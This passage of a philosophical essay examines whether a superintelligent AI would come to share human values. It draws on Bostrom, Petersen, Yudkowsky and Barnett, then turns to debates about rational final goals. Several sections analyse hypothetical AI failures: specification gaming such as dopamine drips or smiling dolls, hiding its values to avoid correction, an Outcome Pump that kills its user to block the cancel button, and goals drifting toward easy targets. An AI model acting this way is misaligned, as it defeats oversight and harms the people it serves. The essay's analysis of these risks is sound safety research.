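Barnett reads Bensinger as warning about a genie that pursues its utility function exactly and is indifferent only to what its makers hoped the function would achieve, although the title can suggest a disobedient genie. On this reading, the machine can complete steps 1 to 4 and still not take step 5, because learning what its makers meant changes its beliefs but not its utility function.

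People also fail to take this step. In a 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. Natural selection has no real intentions, so this is only an analogy. A closer case is a woman who learns that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm. She may owe her parents something, but if she fully understands their purpose and still becomes a dentist, she has not misunderstood her own goals.

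In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala accepts part of Loosemore's criticism, although he had earlier defended MIRI's position. He argues that engineers would train an AI on increasingly open-ended tasks, from stacking coloured blocks to discussing a line of a sonnet, and that doing these well requires working out what the programmer has in mind. An AI that ignored so much context that it responded to "make people happy" by putting them on dopamine drips would already have failed at earlier tasks. Its makers would have noticed if, for example, it had written a sonnet when told to put the red block on the green block.

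This is a good argument about which machines people are likely to build and release, so it bears on the tendency claim but not the possibility claim. It applies less well to a machine that understands its instructions perfectly and follows them only because doing so currently serves some other goal.

Sotala distinguishes two theses that the drip story conflates. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without being hostile to them, because it does not care about some of the things they care about. People pave over ant nests for the same reason. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting AIs to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful engineers may fail. Sotala thinks the drip story illustrates the Indifference Thesis but gives no support to the Difficulty Thesis. He defends only a weaker version of the Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to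 learn and internalise than most other concepts.

He thinks an AI could pass its tests and still have the wrong values if it became superintelligent before its makers had finished teaching it, or if it hid its values so that its makers would not change them. It might also learn values that match human ones in every test but lead to different conclusions in unfamiliar circumstances. He recalls a person high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until rather late in life that crying was a strategy people used to get sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, and realised the mistake only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. So even a long record of suitable behaviour does not guarantee correct understanding, let alone show that someone cares.

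### Whether anyone can learn a final goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, plays devil's advocate against Bostrom, using premises he thinks Bostrom accepts. He argues that even the paperclip machine's goal is too complicated to program in advance. It is unclear whether paperclips include staples, C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, or identical clips in a computer simulation. An engineer could show the machine a sample and tell it to make more things like that, but would still have to say whether "like that" includes the clip's history or the dust on its surface. It is also unclear whether a thing is still a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into "paperclips". This question matters to us because the machine is much less dangerous if paperclips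 must be potentially useful.

Petersen argues that the machine has to learn its final goal, since programmers cannot answer all these questions in advance. But an argument he calls Hume's dilemma seems to show that no agent can learn a final goal. Suppose the machine changes its final goal. If it has a reason for the change, the old goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard was the real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change was arbitrary, and the machine did not learn anything.

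The chess program AlphaZero shows why instrumental goals do not have this problem. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) describes how AlphaZero started with only the rules and found by playing against itself that games go better for the side that keeps its queen. Its preference for keeping the queen directs its play, but also works as a hypothesis about how to win, which results can correct. A final goal is not a hypothesis about how to get anything else, so experience seems unable to correct it.

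People do seem to learn final goals, however. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer more than money, we say he has changed what he fundamentally values, and for the better. We could say instead that he always wanted happiness and has found better means to it. But as Petersen notes, Aristotle thought that calling happiness the chief good was a platitude without an account of what happiness is. It is hard to distinguish finding out what a vague goal amounts to from finding means to it.

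Specificationism builds on this, holding that some practical reasoning consists in filling in ends too abstract to act on. Petersen uses it to answer Hume's dilemma, arguing that an agent can assess a proposed specification by how well it coheres with the agent's other aims and beliefs. He regards coherence as substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a specification that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to change somehow. If the machine learns that a material it planned to use does not exist, it can no longer aim to make clips from that material.

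This shows how an agent could have a reason to make a vague goal precise in a particular way. But coherence alone would not lead it to human values, because too many other goals are also coherent. A specification that counts useless clips can be as consistent as one that counts only useful ones. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

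Bostrom's own proposal for value learning, which builds on work by Daniel Dewey, avoids the dilemma differently. The machine considers many candidate utility functions and assigns each a probability of being the right one. It scores a possible world *w* as

Û(*w*) = Σ P(*Uᵢ* is correct | *w*) · *Uᵢ*(*w*), summed over all candidates *Uᵢ*.

A fixed "value criterion" determines which candidates are correct. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. It will learn about the author and revise its guesses about the contents, but its goal will stay the same. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Bostrom writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Such a machine could come to act on human values in great detail without learning a final goal in the sense that Hume's dilemma rules out, but only because its makers chose a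 criterion that refers to those values.

### From one's future selves to other people

Petersen needs to explain why coherence would lead an agent toward human values in particular, and he tries to do so by looking at how agents plan. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, since a future self with the same goals will continue to serve them. Petersen infers that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate. He points to Parfit's example of a person who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, whom Sharon Street describes as at war with herself.

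It may be unclear which future agents are a program's future selves. A program can copy itself, swap memories or run in several places at once, so there may be no fact about whether the program that carries out a plan is the one that made it. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to view such agents as "teleological threads", identified by the goals they pass on rather than by their bodies or memories. On this view, there is no sharp difference between a future self that fulfils the program's goals and a separate descendant that does so.

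Petersen adds that the machine's goals are also connected to those of its predecessors. Just as it directs its successors toward its own goals, it can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it toward theirs. Learning what they wanted is at least highly relevant to learning what it wants, and may be the same thing. The machine can work out why people would want more paperclips, so it settles on making useful ones.

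The machine's designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss at an office supply shop. But her goals also trace back to other people, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It would have to reconcile many conflicting goals, as it already does with its own. Petersen thinks that looking for coherence among all creatures' goals plausibly is ethical reasoning.

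The step backwards, to the designers' purposes, is the hardest to accept. A paperclip machine has a reason to direct its successors, because successors that share its goal will make more paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt its designers' wider purposes, which would usually mean making fewer. Petersen can reply that his machine has not yet settled on a goal and so has no goal to protect. That reply is fair for a machine built to treat its designers' purposes as evidence about its own goal, but it does not explain why every rational agent with an unsettled goal would treat them that way.

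The argument about blurred boundaries also fails to establish impartial concern, which would require that the distinction between self and others not matter at all. Petersen only replaces a sharp distinction with a gradual one. Even if no sharp line separates a program from its copies, the program may be far more closely connected to some agents than to others, and may therefore give their goals more weight.

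Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument relies on many claims that are each plausible but much less plausible together. The argument also does not apply to goals simple enough to need no learning. He agreed that we would be in serious trouble if engineers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, and if this goal were enough to produce a superintelligence. In his 2020 paper, he called the earlier argument "pretty cold" comfort, though the best he could concoct in reply to Bostrom.

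### Three machines told to make people happy

Suppose three equally intelligent machines are each instructed to make people happy. The dopamine machine maximises the average level of dopamine in human brains, because its programmers used this as their measure of happiness. The intention machine has the goal of doing whatever its makers meant. The classifier machine maximises the score that its neural network gives to each scene. Its makers trained the network on many scenes they had labelled happy or unhappy, and they labelled the scenes of sedated hospital patients unhappy.

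All three know that their makers would be horrified by dopamine drips. The intention machine gives a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis that its makers meant lives that people are glad to lead, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that they meant dopamine. Suppose that better health, housing and company would score 80 on the first hypothesis and 60 on the second, while the drip would score 0 and 100. The expected utility of better lives is then 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 60 = 79.8, and that of the drip is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. With invented but reasonable scores for the other machines, the comparison looks like this:

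| Plan | Dopamine machine | Intention machine | Classifier machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better health, housing and company | 60 | 79.8 | 90 |
| A dopamine drip for everyone | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Vast numbers of tiny smiling dolls | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The dopamine machine chooses the drip. It knows what its makers meant, but it doesn't use that fact to rank its plans. The classifier machine rejects the drip because its training covered something similar. As long as it can only bring about ordinary scenes, it will choose much as the intention machine does. Once it can manufacture tiny smiling dolls, which nobody thought to include in the training data, it prefers them to anything it could do for people. Hibbard objects that a superintelligence could surely tell a doll from a person. This machine can, but it chooses its actions by its network's score.

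Only the intention machine reaches the argument's conclusion, and it does so by ordinary epistemic and instrumental rationality. What its makers meant is a question of fact, and its goal gives it a reason to find the answer. If it were less certain of the answer, it would also have a reason to ask before acting.

Even so, the conclusion depends on what the machine was told to serve and by whom. If its makers meant that only their own friends should be happy, finding out what they meant will not make it care about anyone else. "What the makers meant" also needs to be specified, because people mean different things when they speak in haste and after reflection. And the machine has this goal only because somebody succeeded in building it in, a task that Bensinger said could not be left to the machine.

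### A person who does not know what she wants

A person can be in a position like the intention machine's, except that she also plays the role of the maker. Suppose a graduate wants a career she will find worthwhile and must choose between law and teaching. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that law is the right career for her and a 0.4 chance that teaching is. The right career has a utility of 10 for her and the wrong one has none. If she chooses law now, her expected utility is 6. If she could find out for certain by spending a year trying both, which would reduce her utility by 1, her expected utility would be 9. Instrumental rationality requires her to find out, and epistemic rationality requires her to believe what she discovers, even if it disappoints her.

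So the argument is right that a rational agent who is unsure of her own goals will usually investigate them. She may do this partly by watching herself, since, as Petersen observes, people sometimes learn what they value only by seeing how they behave. But she is learning about her own values, which will overlap a good deal with other people's because she is human. A paperclip machine that investigated its goal would find no such overlap.

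The calculation also assumes that there is already a fact about which career suits her. Sometimes there is none, and either career would become worthwhile if she committed to it. Specificationism describes this case better, since she makes her goal more definite while choosing. Reason may leave her more than one acceptable way to do so.

People can also make their aims cohere too easily, like the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because desires shift to fit the facts instead of beliefs shifting to fit desires. He warns that value-learning machines would have an incentive to do the same, since a machine scores better if its goal drifts toward something easy to achieve. The fox's desires fit his circumstances better than before, and so do Scrooge's once he has neighbours to celebrate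 with. Coherence alone therefore can't explain why Scrooge's change is an improvement and the fox's is an evasion.

### Complexity of value

Step 4 of the argument relies on the claim that human goals are complicated and intertwined, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually accept. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky says that engineers would need to write a great deal of information into an AI for it to act rightly without looking at humans again, because no short program picks out the outcomes that people value. The technical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing.

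The orthogonality thesis allows for agents with simple goals. Complexity of value adds only that human goals, the ones we would want an AI to have, are complicated. Yudkowsky notes that if they were hardly more complex than the goal of making diamonds, paperclip machines would still be possible, but it might not be especially hard to build a benevolent machine instead.

As evidence, he offers the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These values don't seem to reduce to one another, although people often pursue one for the sake of another. A little more freedom, for example, can make someone a little happier, but a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have better options than freedom, such as producing a large number of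 brains in a state of maximum happiness. Most people would think that this outcome lacked other things they value.

Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three propositions: human value contains many independent facts, no clever principle compresses them, and small errors in specifying them can destroy most of the value. He illustrates the first with an AI that asks its makers what worthwhile happiness is. It suggests tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a convincing simulation. Each time, its makers have to tell it something that their earlier answers did not imply.

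Yudkowsky argues for incompressibility by counting strings. There are 2^8000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2^7921 strings of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one in 2^79 of the 1,000-byte strings could be shortened by even ten bytes. This holds for strings chosen at random, but human values came from evolution and culture, which might have left a pattern, so Frankena's list is better evidence. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof that every attempt at a simple principle must fail.

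The claim about errors is that a specification with only 950 of its 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. The missing part might be the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the life the specification describes. Losing all the value is plausible in that case, but much less so if the missing part is, say, the pleasure of a good reputation.

Yudkowsky also contrasts values with beliefs. Truth-finding has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit and avoid snakes, and those minds later worked out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in many situations may behave badly in one that differs from all of them, even while its beliefs remain accurate. This makes the critics' conclusion harder to reach, because the more detailed human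 values are, the less likely an agent is to end up with them unless something in its goal points it toward humans.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device may do this by throwing her out. An emergency button lets users cancel an outcome they regret. But the device avoids any future in which someone presses the button, and it can do so by dropping a burning beam on the user before he reaches it. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story shows why literal wishes are dangerous, but we can learn little from it about a machine that knows what the user meant.

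### What language models change

The Outcome Pump needed a full specification because it had no knowledge of people. Large language models learn a lot about people by learning to predict text. Sotala had already noted that an algorithm trained to tell whether English sentences are valid learns, as a side effect, to represent many regularities in the world. Complexity of value still seemed correct to him, but it had become much less intuitively compelling as a reason to expect failure, since complicated human concepts might not be very hard to learn.

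Barnett pressed this point in 2023, after GPT-4 became available. He distinguished understanding human values from solving what MIRI called the value identification problem, producing an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understood the difference might lie about it or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4 about an outcome, and it usually gives a sensible answer. Barnett argued that this comes close to solving the problem, at least to the standard of an average person's judgement, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought.

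Barnett's evidence that they had expected more difficulty includes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks. In his view, complexity of value shows only that engineers must let machines learn human values instead of writing them out by hand.

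Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. This answers the claim that MIRI expected AI to remain ignorant of human values, but Barnett had explicitly denied making that claim. Barnett's claim was about having a usable function before superintelligence arrived. In a passage he quotes, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues concedes that they had not foreseen such good language ability so early.

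They also disagree about how good the function has to be. Barnett considers human-level moral judgement a reasonable standard. That may be enough for a system that asks for advice on ordinary choices. But a model that is right about nearly every ordinary case may be wrong about cases designed to fool it. A superintelligence that maximised the model's ratings would be a classifier machine, and it would search for outcomes that the model rated highly by mistake.

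Language models make it easier to build something like the intention machine. Its makers no longer need to write down everything they value, because a short instruction can refer to knowledge the model already has. This weakens the argument from complexity as a reason to expect failure. But the model's knowledge does not supply step 5, and Barnett says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. A model that follows its users' intentions does so because of how its developers trained it, not because understanding those intentions was enough.

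Developers also have to decide what to train it on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. A preference for one answer over another is easy to record, but people may choose the more flattering answer even though they value honesty. A system trained on such choices could predict very accurately which answers people pick and still be mistaken about what they value.

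## The view that reason rules out some final goals

Some philosophers argue that a final goal can be irrational even when the agent knows exactly what the goal means. They deny the normative claim, that reason cannot fault a final goal for its content. Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls the Humean view the theory to beat. Some form of it seems to underlie the theories of rationality that social scientists and decision theorists mostly use, and its opponents usually agree that desires give people reasons but think other things do too. The critics therefore look for an example or a rule that a Humean would find hard to give up.

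### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal how pleasant or painful his future will be, except on Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone when a Tuesday arrives, but he doesn't care beforehand what he will feel that day. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one the day after. He makes no factual mistake, since he knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will be the one in pain.

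On Hume's account, we can call the man's preference unreasonable only if it rests on a false judgement, and it doesn't. Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational, because the man's reason to mind a pain is how it feels, and that doesn't depend on the date. If he wanted to be well for a concert on Wednesday, he could give a reason for choosing Tuesday, but he chooses it only because it is a Tuesday.

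The example avoids moral disagreement because the man harms only himself. If Parfit is right, the normative claim is false, at least when stated without exceptions. It doesn't follow that wanting only paperclips is irrational. Parfit's man minds pain on six days of the week, so a critic can ask him why the seventh is different. The paperclip machine's goal contains no such arbitrary exception about pain. Some preferences about timing are also hard to condemn. Many philosophers think it reasonable to prefer a long painful operation that is already over to a short one still to come.

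### Hortense's plot against herself

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) examines what living with this preference would be like. Petersen recounts her example of Hortense, who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes it will no longer be a future Tuesday, and that she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to arrange in advance to stop her Tuesday self from cancelling, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the appointment. The plan has to work even though her Tuesday self will remember every detail of it.

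The conflict comes from the way her preference refers to the present. Suppose an agent scores a schedule by

U = −Σ *w*(*d*) · pain(*d*), summed over today and every later day *d*.

Somebody who cares equally about all her days gives each day a weight *w*(*d*) of 1. For Hortense, *w*(*d*) is 0 if *d* is a future Tuesday and 1 otherwise. Suppose an operation on Tuesday would cause 90 units of pain and one on Wednesday would cause 5. On Monday, the Tuesday operation scores 0 and the Wednesday one −5, so she books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, the scores are −90 and −5, so she cancels. She has learned nothing in between, but her weights have changed, so she seems to alternate between two goals rather than have one strange goal.

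A Humean can therefore explain why Parfit's man seems irrational without criticising the content of his goal. The man's plans defeat one another, and his fault is a lack of unity over time. Parfit stipulates that the man regards his Tuesday self as just as much himself, but Street doubts that this fits someone who plots against that self without mercy. Hortense could avoid the trouble by paying for the anaesthetic, as Street also points out, and would then behave like everybody else.

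We can test whether the content of the odd preference is at fault by imagining an agent who has it without inner conflict. This agent would give pain a weight of 0 on every Tuesday, including the present one. Street describes such a person, Indy, whose bizarre evolutionary history causes his psychology to change every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is as calm about it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Street thinks he is not obviously irrational once we imagine him vividly.

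Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on them. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Petersen agrees that Indy, like the rest of us, simply avoids the distress that pain normally causes.

Chappell proposes a purer case, a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preference is about Tuesday itself. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he will choose Tuesday. If Indy is offered the same choice, either he chooses Wednesday, in which case he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, or he chooses Tuesday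 and no longer looks reasonable.

This isolates the disputed preference, but the remaining argument against it is an intuition. The man's weights never change, and his plans don't defeat one another. While the machine is running he will want it to stop, but only because he is wrong about the date. On Hume's account, the false belief behind his protest is unreasonable, but the choice that put him in the machine is not. That conclusion is hard to accept, which is better evidence for Parfit than anything about Hortense, but a Humean can accept it without contradiction.

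### Why anyone must take the means to an end

Almost everyone, Humeans included, thinks that people should take the means to their ends. The man who sits singing in the burning hotel breaks this rule. It is less clear where the rule gets its authority. The rule cannot simply be one more thing he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by adapting a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. In the original, a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion. Likewise, giving the man in the hotel the further end of taking the means to his ends wouldn't help, because he would have to take the means to that end too, and he already fails to take the means to the ends he has.

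The philosopher James Dreier argues that means-end reasoning has a special status because nobody could respond to reasons for action without it. He infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. According to the encyclopedia, this inference is doubtful because a disposition that people need in order to respond to reasons may not determine what reasons they have. Opponents of Hume argue instead that if the means-end rule binds people whatever they want, then reason makes at least one demand that does not come from desire, and Humeans cannot object in principle to others.

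The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She argues that the rule to take the means to one's ends cannot stand alone, so the view that it is the only requirement of practical reason is incoherent.

1. A rule that nobody could break gives no guidance.
2. If a person's end is just whatever moves her most at the time, she cannot break the rule about means. Whenever she seems to neglect the means to one end, it turns out that she was pursuing another.
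3. So having an end must involve committing oneself to it, in a way that persists when the desire weakens.
4. A commitment can bind a person only if she has a reason to make it. Otherwise she could drop it whenever the means became unpleasant.
5. There can therefore be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles telling us which ends to adopt.

*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) opens with the king in *The Little Prince*, who illustrates the first step. The king wants above all to be obeyed, so when he forbids the prince to yawn and learns that the prince can't help it, he orders him to yawn instead. Orders adjusted to fit what people do anyway cannot guide them.

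Humeans can accept the first step and still explain how people break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants health more than anything but lights a cigarette out of habit. If his behaviour defined his ends, he would be pursuing the cigarette and making no mistake. But on a desire-based theory, his strongest desire is for health even while he smokes, so he ought not to light up. His mistake requires a desire that his behaviour does not always express, but it doesn't require a further reason to want health.

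The fourth step is also open to doubt because a person can follow the rule either by taking the means or by giving up the end. The madman who intends to start a nuclear war can make his attitudes coherent by pressing the button or by giving up the plan, so he can be incoherent without having any reason to start a war. Korsgaard can answer that he must at least regard the war as worth starting, since otherwise he would have no commitment to betray. But this requires only that he think he has a reason. In *Practical reason*, Broome draws a related distinction between rationality and normativity, arguing that "practical reason" can refer to either and that philosophers often fuse the two. Korsgaard's argument has to show not only that taking the means is rational but also that there really are reasons for adopting some ends over others.

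Others reject an earlier step in the argument. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, denies that there is any such rule for Korsgaard to build on. He finds no version that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also break. This removes the premise Hume's opponents rely on, but Finlay then needs another account of what is wrong with the man in the hotel. *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives* (2006) defends the idea that reason can guide people without Korsgaard's Kantian method, and denies that "why should I care about performing the means to my ends?" is a serious worry.

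### A consistent Caligula

Korsgaard (1992) gives a Kantian answer to the question of which ends reason requires, if it requires any. Her Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, start from people's ability to step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. On her account, nothing in an end itself settles whether it is worth pursuing, so someone who decides that it is must regard her own capacity for rational choice as what gives the end its value. Since other people have the same capacity, consistency requires her to treat it as a source of value in them too. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* traces the resulting obligations to a person's identity as a potential citizen of what Kant called a kingdom of ends, a community whose members respect one another's purposes.

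If this argument worked, a fully rational agent with any end at all would have to respect everybody. Petersen notes that superintelligences would then be guaranteed to be ethical, provided that a mind has to be coherent to be intelligent. He calls the argument highly controversial. Gibbard replied to it in 1999 with the example of a coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

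We can suppose that this Caligula has transitive preferences and effective plans. He has no false beliefs about what his victims feel, because he needs to know this to make them suffer more. He wants the same thing on Tuesdays as on other days, so his desires don't conflict as Hortense's do.

A Kantian might accuse him of making an exception of himself by treating his own choices as important and his victims' as worthless. But his goal is suffering wherever it occurs, and he may accept that his own torment would serve it equally well. He may also think suffering is worth producing because of what it is, as a doctor may value health for what it is, rather than because he chose it. If he values his own capacity for choice only as a means to suffering, consistency requires him to value other people's capacity only to the extent that it is also a means to suffering.

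Korsgaard can reply that both Caligula and the doctor are wrong about where value comes from. That may be so, but then she is accusing Caligula of holding a false view about value rather than conflicting attitudes. To show a conflict, she would have to identify two attitudes of his that he cannot consistently hold together, using only what he already accepts.

Gibbard's example counts against the attempt to derive morality from consistency, but it doesn't support the claim that Caligula's goal is beyond rational criticism. Parfit could agree that Caligula is perfectly consistent and still call it irrational to want suffering for its own sake.

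### Maurice's three choices

Humeans who think that preferences must be consistent face a different problem. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome argues that their position is unstable. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preference is ever irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. For example, moderate Humeans accept transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C cannot rationally prefer C to A. Decision theory includes rules of this kind, so anyone who thinks that an agent may give outcomes any utilities, provided its preferences are consistent, is a moderate Humean.

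His example is Maurice, whose preferences Mamou (2018) reconstructs in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice chooses staying at home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences form a circle and seem to break the rule.

Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, but nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. So for him, staying home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying home after refusing the mountains. He ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 then fit all three choices, and his preferences are no longer circular.

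Explanations like this are often good. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest whose friend will eat whichever of two fruits he leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when both fruits are apples, he politely takes the small one. This isn't irrational, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves his friend with the small one.

But the method can make any pattern of choices consistent with transitivity. Suppose we include in each outcome's description the option the person turned down. Three options then give three pairs to choose between and six outcomes, each of which occurs in only one choice. Transitivity restricts choices only when at least one outcome occurs in two of them, so no pattern of choices could violate it.

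Broome concludes that something must limit how finely people may describe outcomes, and he offers two ways to do this. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any description but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when no difference justifies a preference. Moderate Humeans can accept neither, because both imply that some preferences are irrational on their own. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome says that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

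### What Maurice cares about

Dreier tries to defend the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice himself cares about. If Maurice never noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it but doesn't care how home compares with mountaineering in particular, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he should be able to answer a question about a choice that nobody could offer him. He prefers staying home after turning down Rome over going to Rome, and he prefers Rome over mountaineering. He should therefore prefer staying home after turning down Rome over mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because refusing to go mountaineering would make staying home the cowardly outcome. But he can ask himself whether he would rather stay home than climb if nobody could think him a coward, and transitivity still restricts his answer.

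Mamou thinks that this test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice because she likes skiing better than staying at home and Rome better than skiing, but gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Rome therefore has to be described in two ways, with and without homesickness, while one description of home is enough. If she prefers skiing to any way of staying at home, she fails the test even though her choices make sense. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. With ten options, describing each outcome by what the person chose and what she refused gives 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs to compare.

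Mamou's own answer is that decision theory applies only once we have described everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about betting on coloured balls lists only the winnings, which is a complete description only if the gambler takes no pleasure in the colours. Maurice may say that the description with three outcomes is complete, or the one with four, but not both. If the description with three is complete, he is irrational. On this view, choosing the right description is a task for a separate theory, so Broome has not refuted moderate Humeanism.

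Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may seem to avoid the problem, because it values a coarse description at the probability-weighted average of the finer ones. If Maurice thinks it equally likely that staying at home will or won't look cowardly, plain "staying at home" is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 to him. That puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so his preferences don't form a circle. One could then say that Maurice ought to take the word "home" at face value. Mamou replies that this would be a requirement about understanding an offer, and that someone who reads more into the offer is not irrational for doing so.

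He admits that an opponent of Hume might still win the argument over which descriptions to allow, which is a large concession because that was Broome's question. But a Humean can say that facts about the agent settle which descriptions to allow. Maurice cannot make himself care about cowardice by announcing that he does, so an excuse invented afterwards doesn't make his preferences consistent. A person who really did care about every option she had refused could choose in any pattern without being inconsistent. Broome would regard this as a sign that the rule had become empty, while a Humean can say that she is strange but consistent. The Humean must then accept that an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell her from someone who is confused.

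If Broome is right, his limits might well exclude a preference that depends only on the date, which would make Parfit's man irrational. They might also exclude the paperclip machine's goal, if the number of paperclips in the world could not justify a preference. Caligula's case is harder because the amount of suffering in the world clearly can justify a preference, and a rule about when people must be indifferent does not determine which way that preference should go. To call him irrational, we would also need the premise that less suffering is better, which Broome's argument from consistency does not establish.

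### Whether an irrational goal makes a worse planner

Bostrom can accept that Parfit's man and Caligula are irrational, because his thesis requires only that such agents could still predict and plan well. Petersen objects that this reply relies on a sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals, which becomes unclear when an agent is still working out what a complicated goal amounts to. He also cites the philosopher Michael Smith, who concluded from Parfit's case that we cannot clearly separate theories with only procedural principles of rationality from those that add substantive ones.

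Petersen thinks Bostrom is in any case committed to calling Hortense instrumentally irrational. Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, but Hortense's final goals change twice a week.

Hortense's changes of goal do make her a worse planner, because she uses money and ingenuity to work against herself. But she can have an instrumental reason to prevent a change without being able to prevent it, and she hires the thugs to try to get her present goal achieved despite the change. Bostrom also allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain, so Hortense might be a brilliant engineer who cannot manage her hospital appointments.

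Whether Petersen's objection succeeds depends on what the other supposedly irrational agents lose by their faults.

| Agent | Why someone might call it irrational | Effect on its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hortense | Her goals alternate | She works against herself |
| Maurice, if he doesn't care about cowardice | His preferences form a circle | He can pay to go round it |
| A man indifferent to all Tuesdays | The date cannot justify a preference | None |
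| Caligula | Suffering is not worth producing | None |
| The paperclip machine | Paperclips are not worth everything else | None |

If Maurice has a place on the mountaineering trip, he will pay a pound to exchange it for Rome, another to exchange Rome for staying at home, and a third to exchange home for the mountains. He then has the place he started with and is three pounds poorer. The last three agents don't lose anything in this way. Their critics object to what they want, but the objection doesn't imply that they will be worse at getting it.

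A blurred line between final and instrumental goals does not change this, because some cases can still be clear. A machine that is unsure whether staples count as paperclips may be near the line, but one that counts pieces of wire of a fixed alloy and shape is not, and Petersen admits that his argument does not cover it. Smith may be right that philosophers cannot sort the principles of rationality neatly into two kinds, but this threatens the possibility claim only if breaking a substantive principle makes an agent predict or plan badly.

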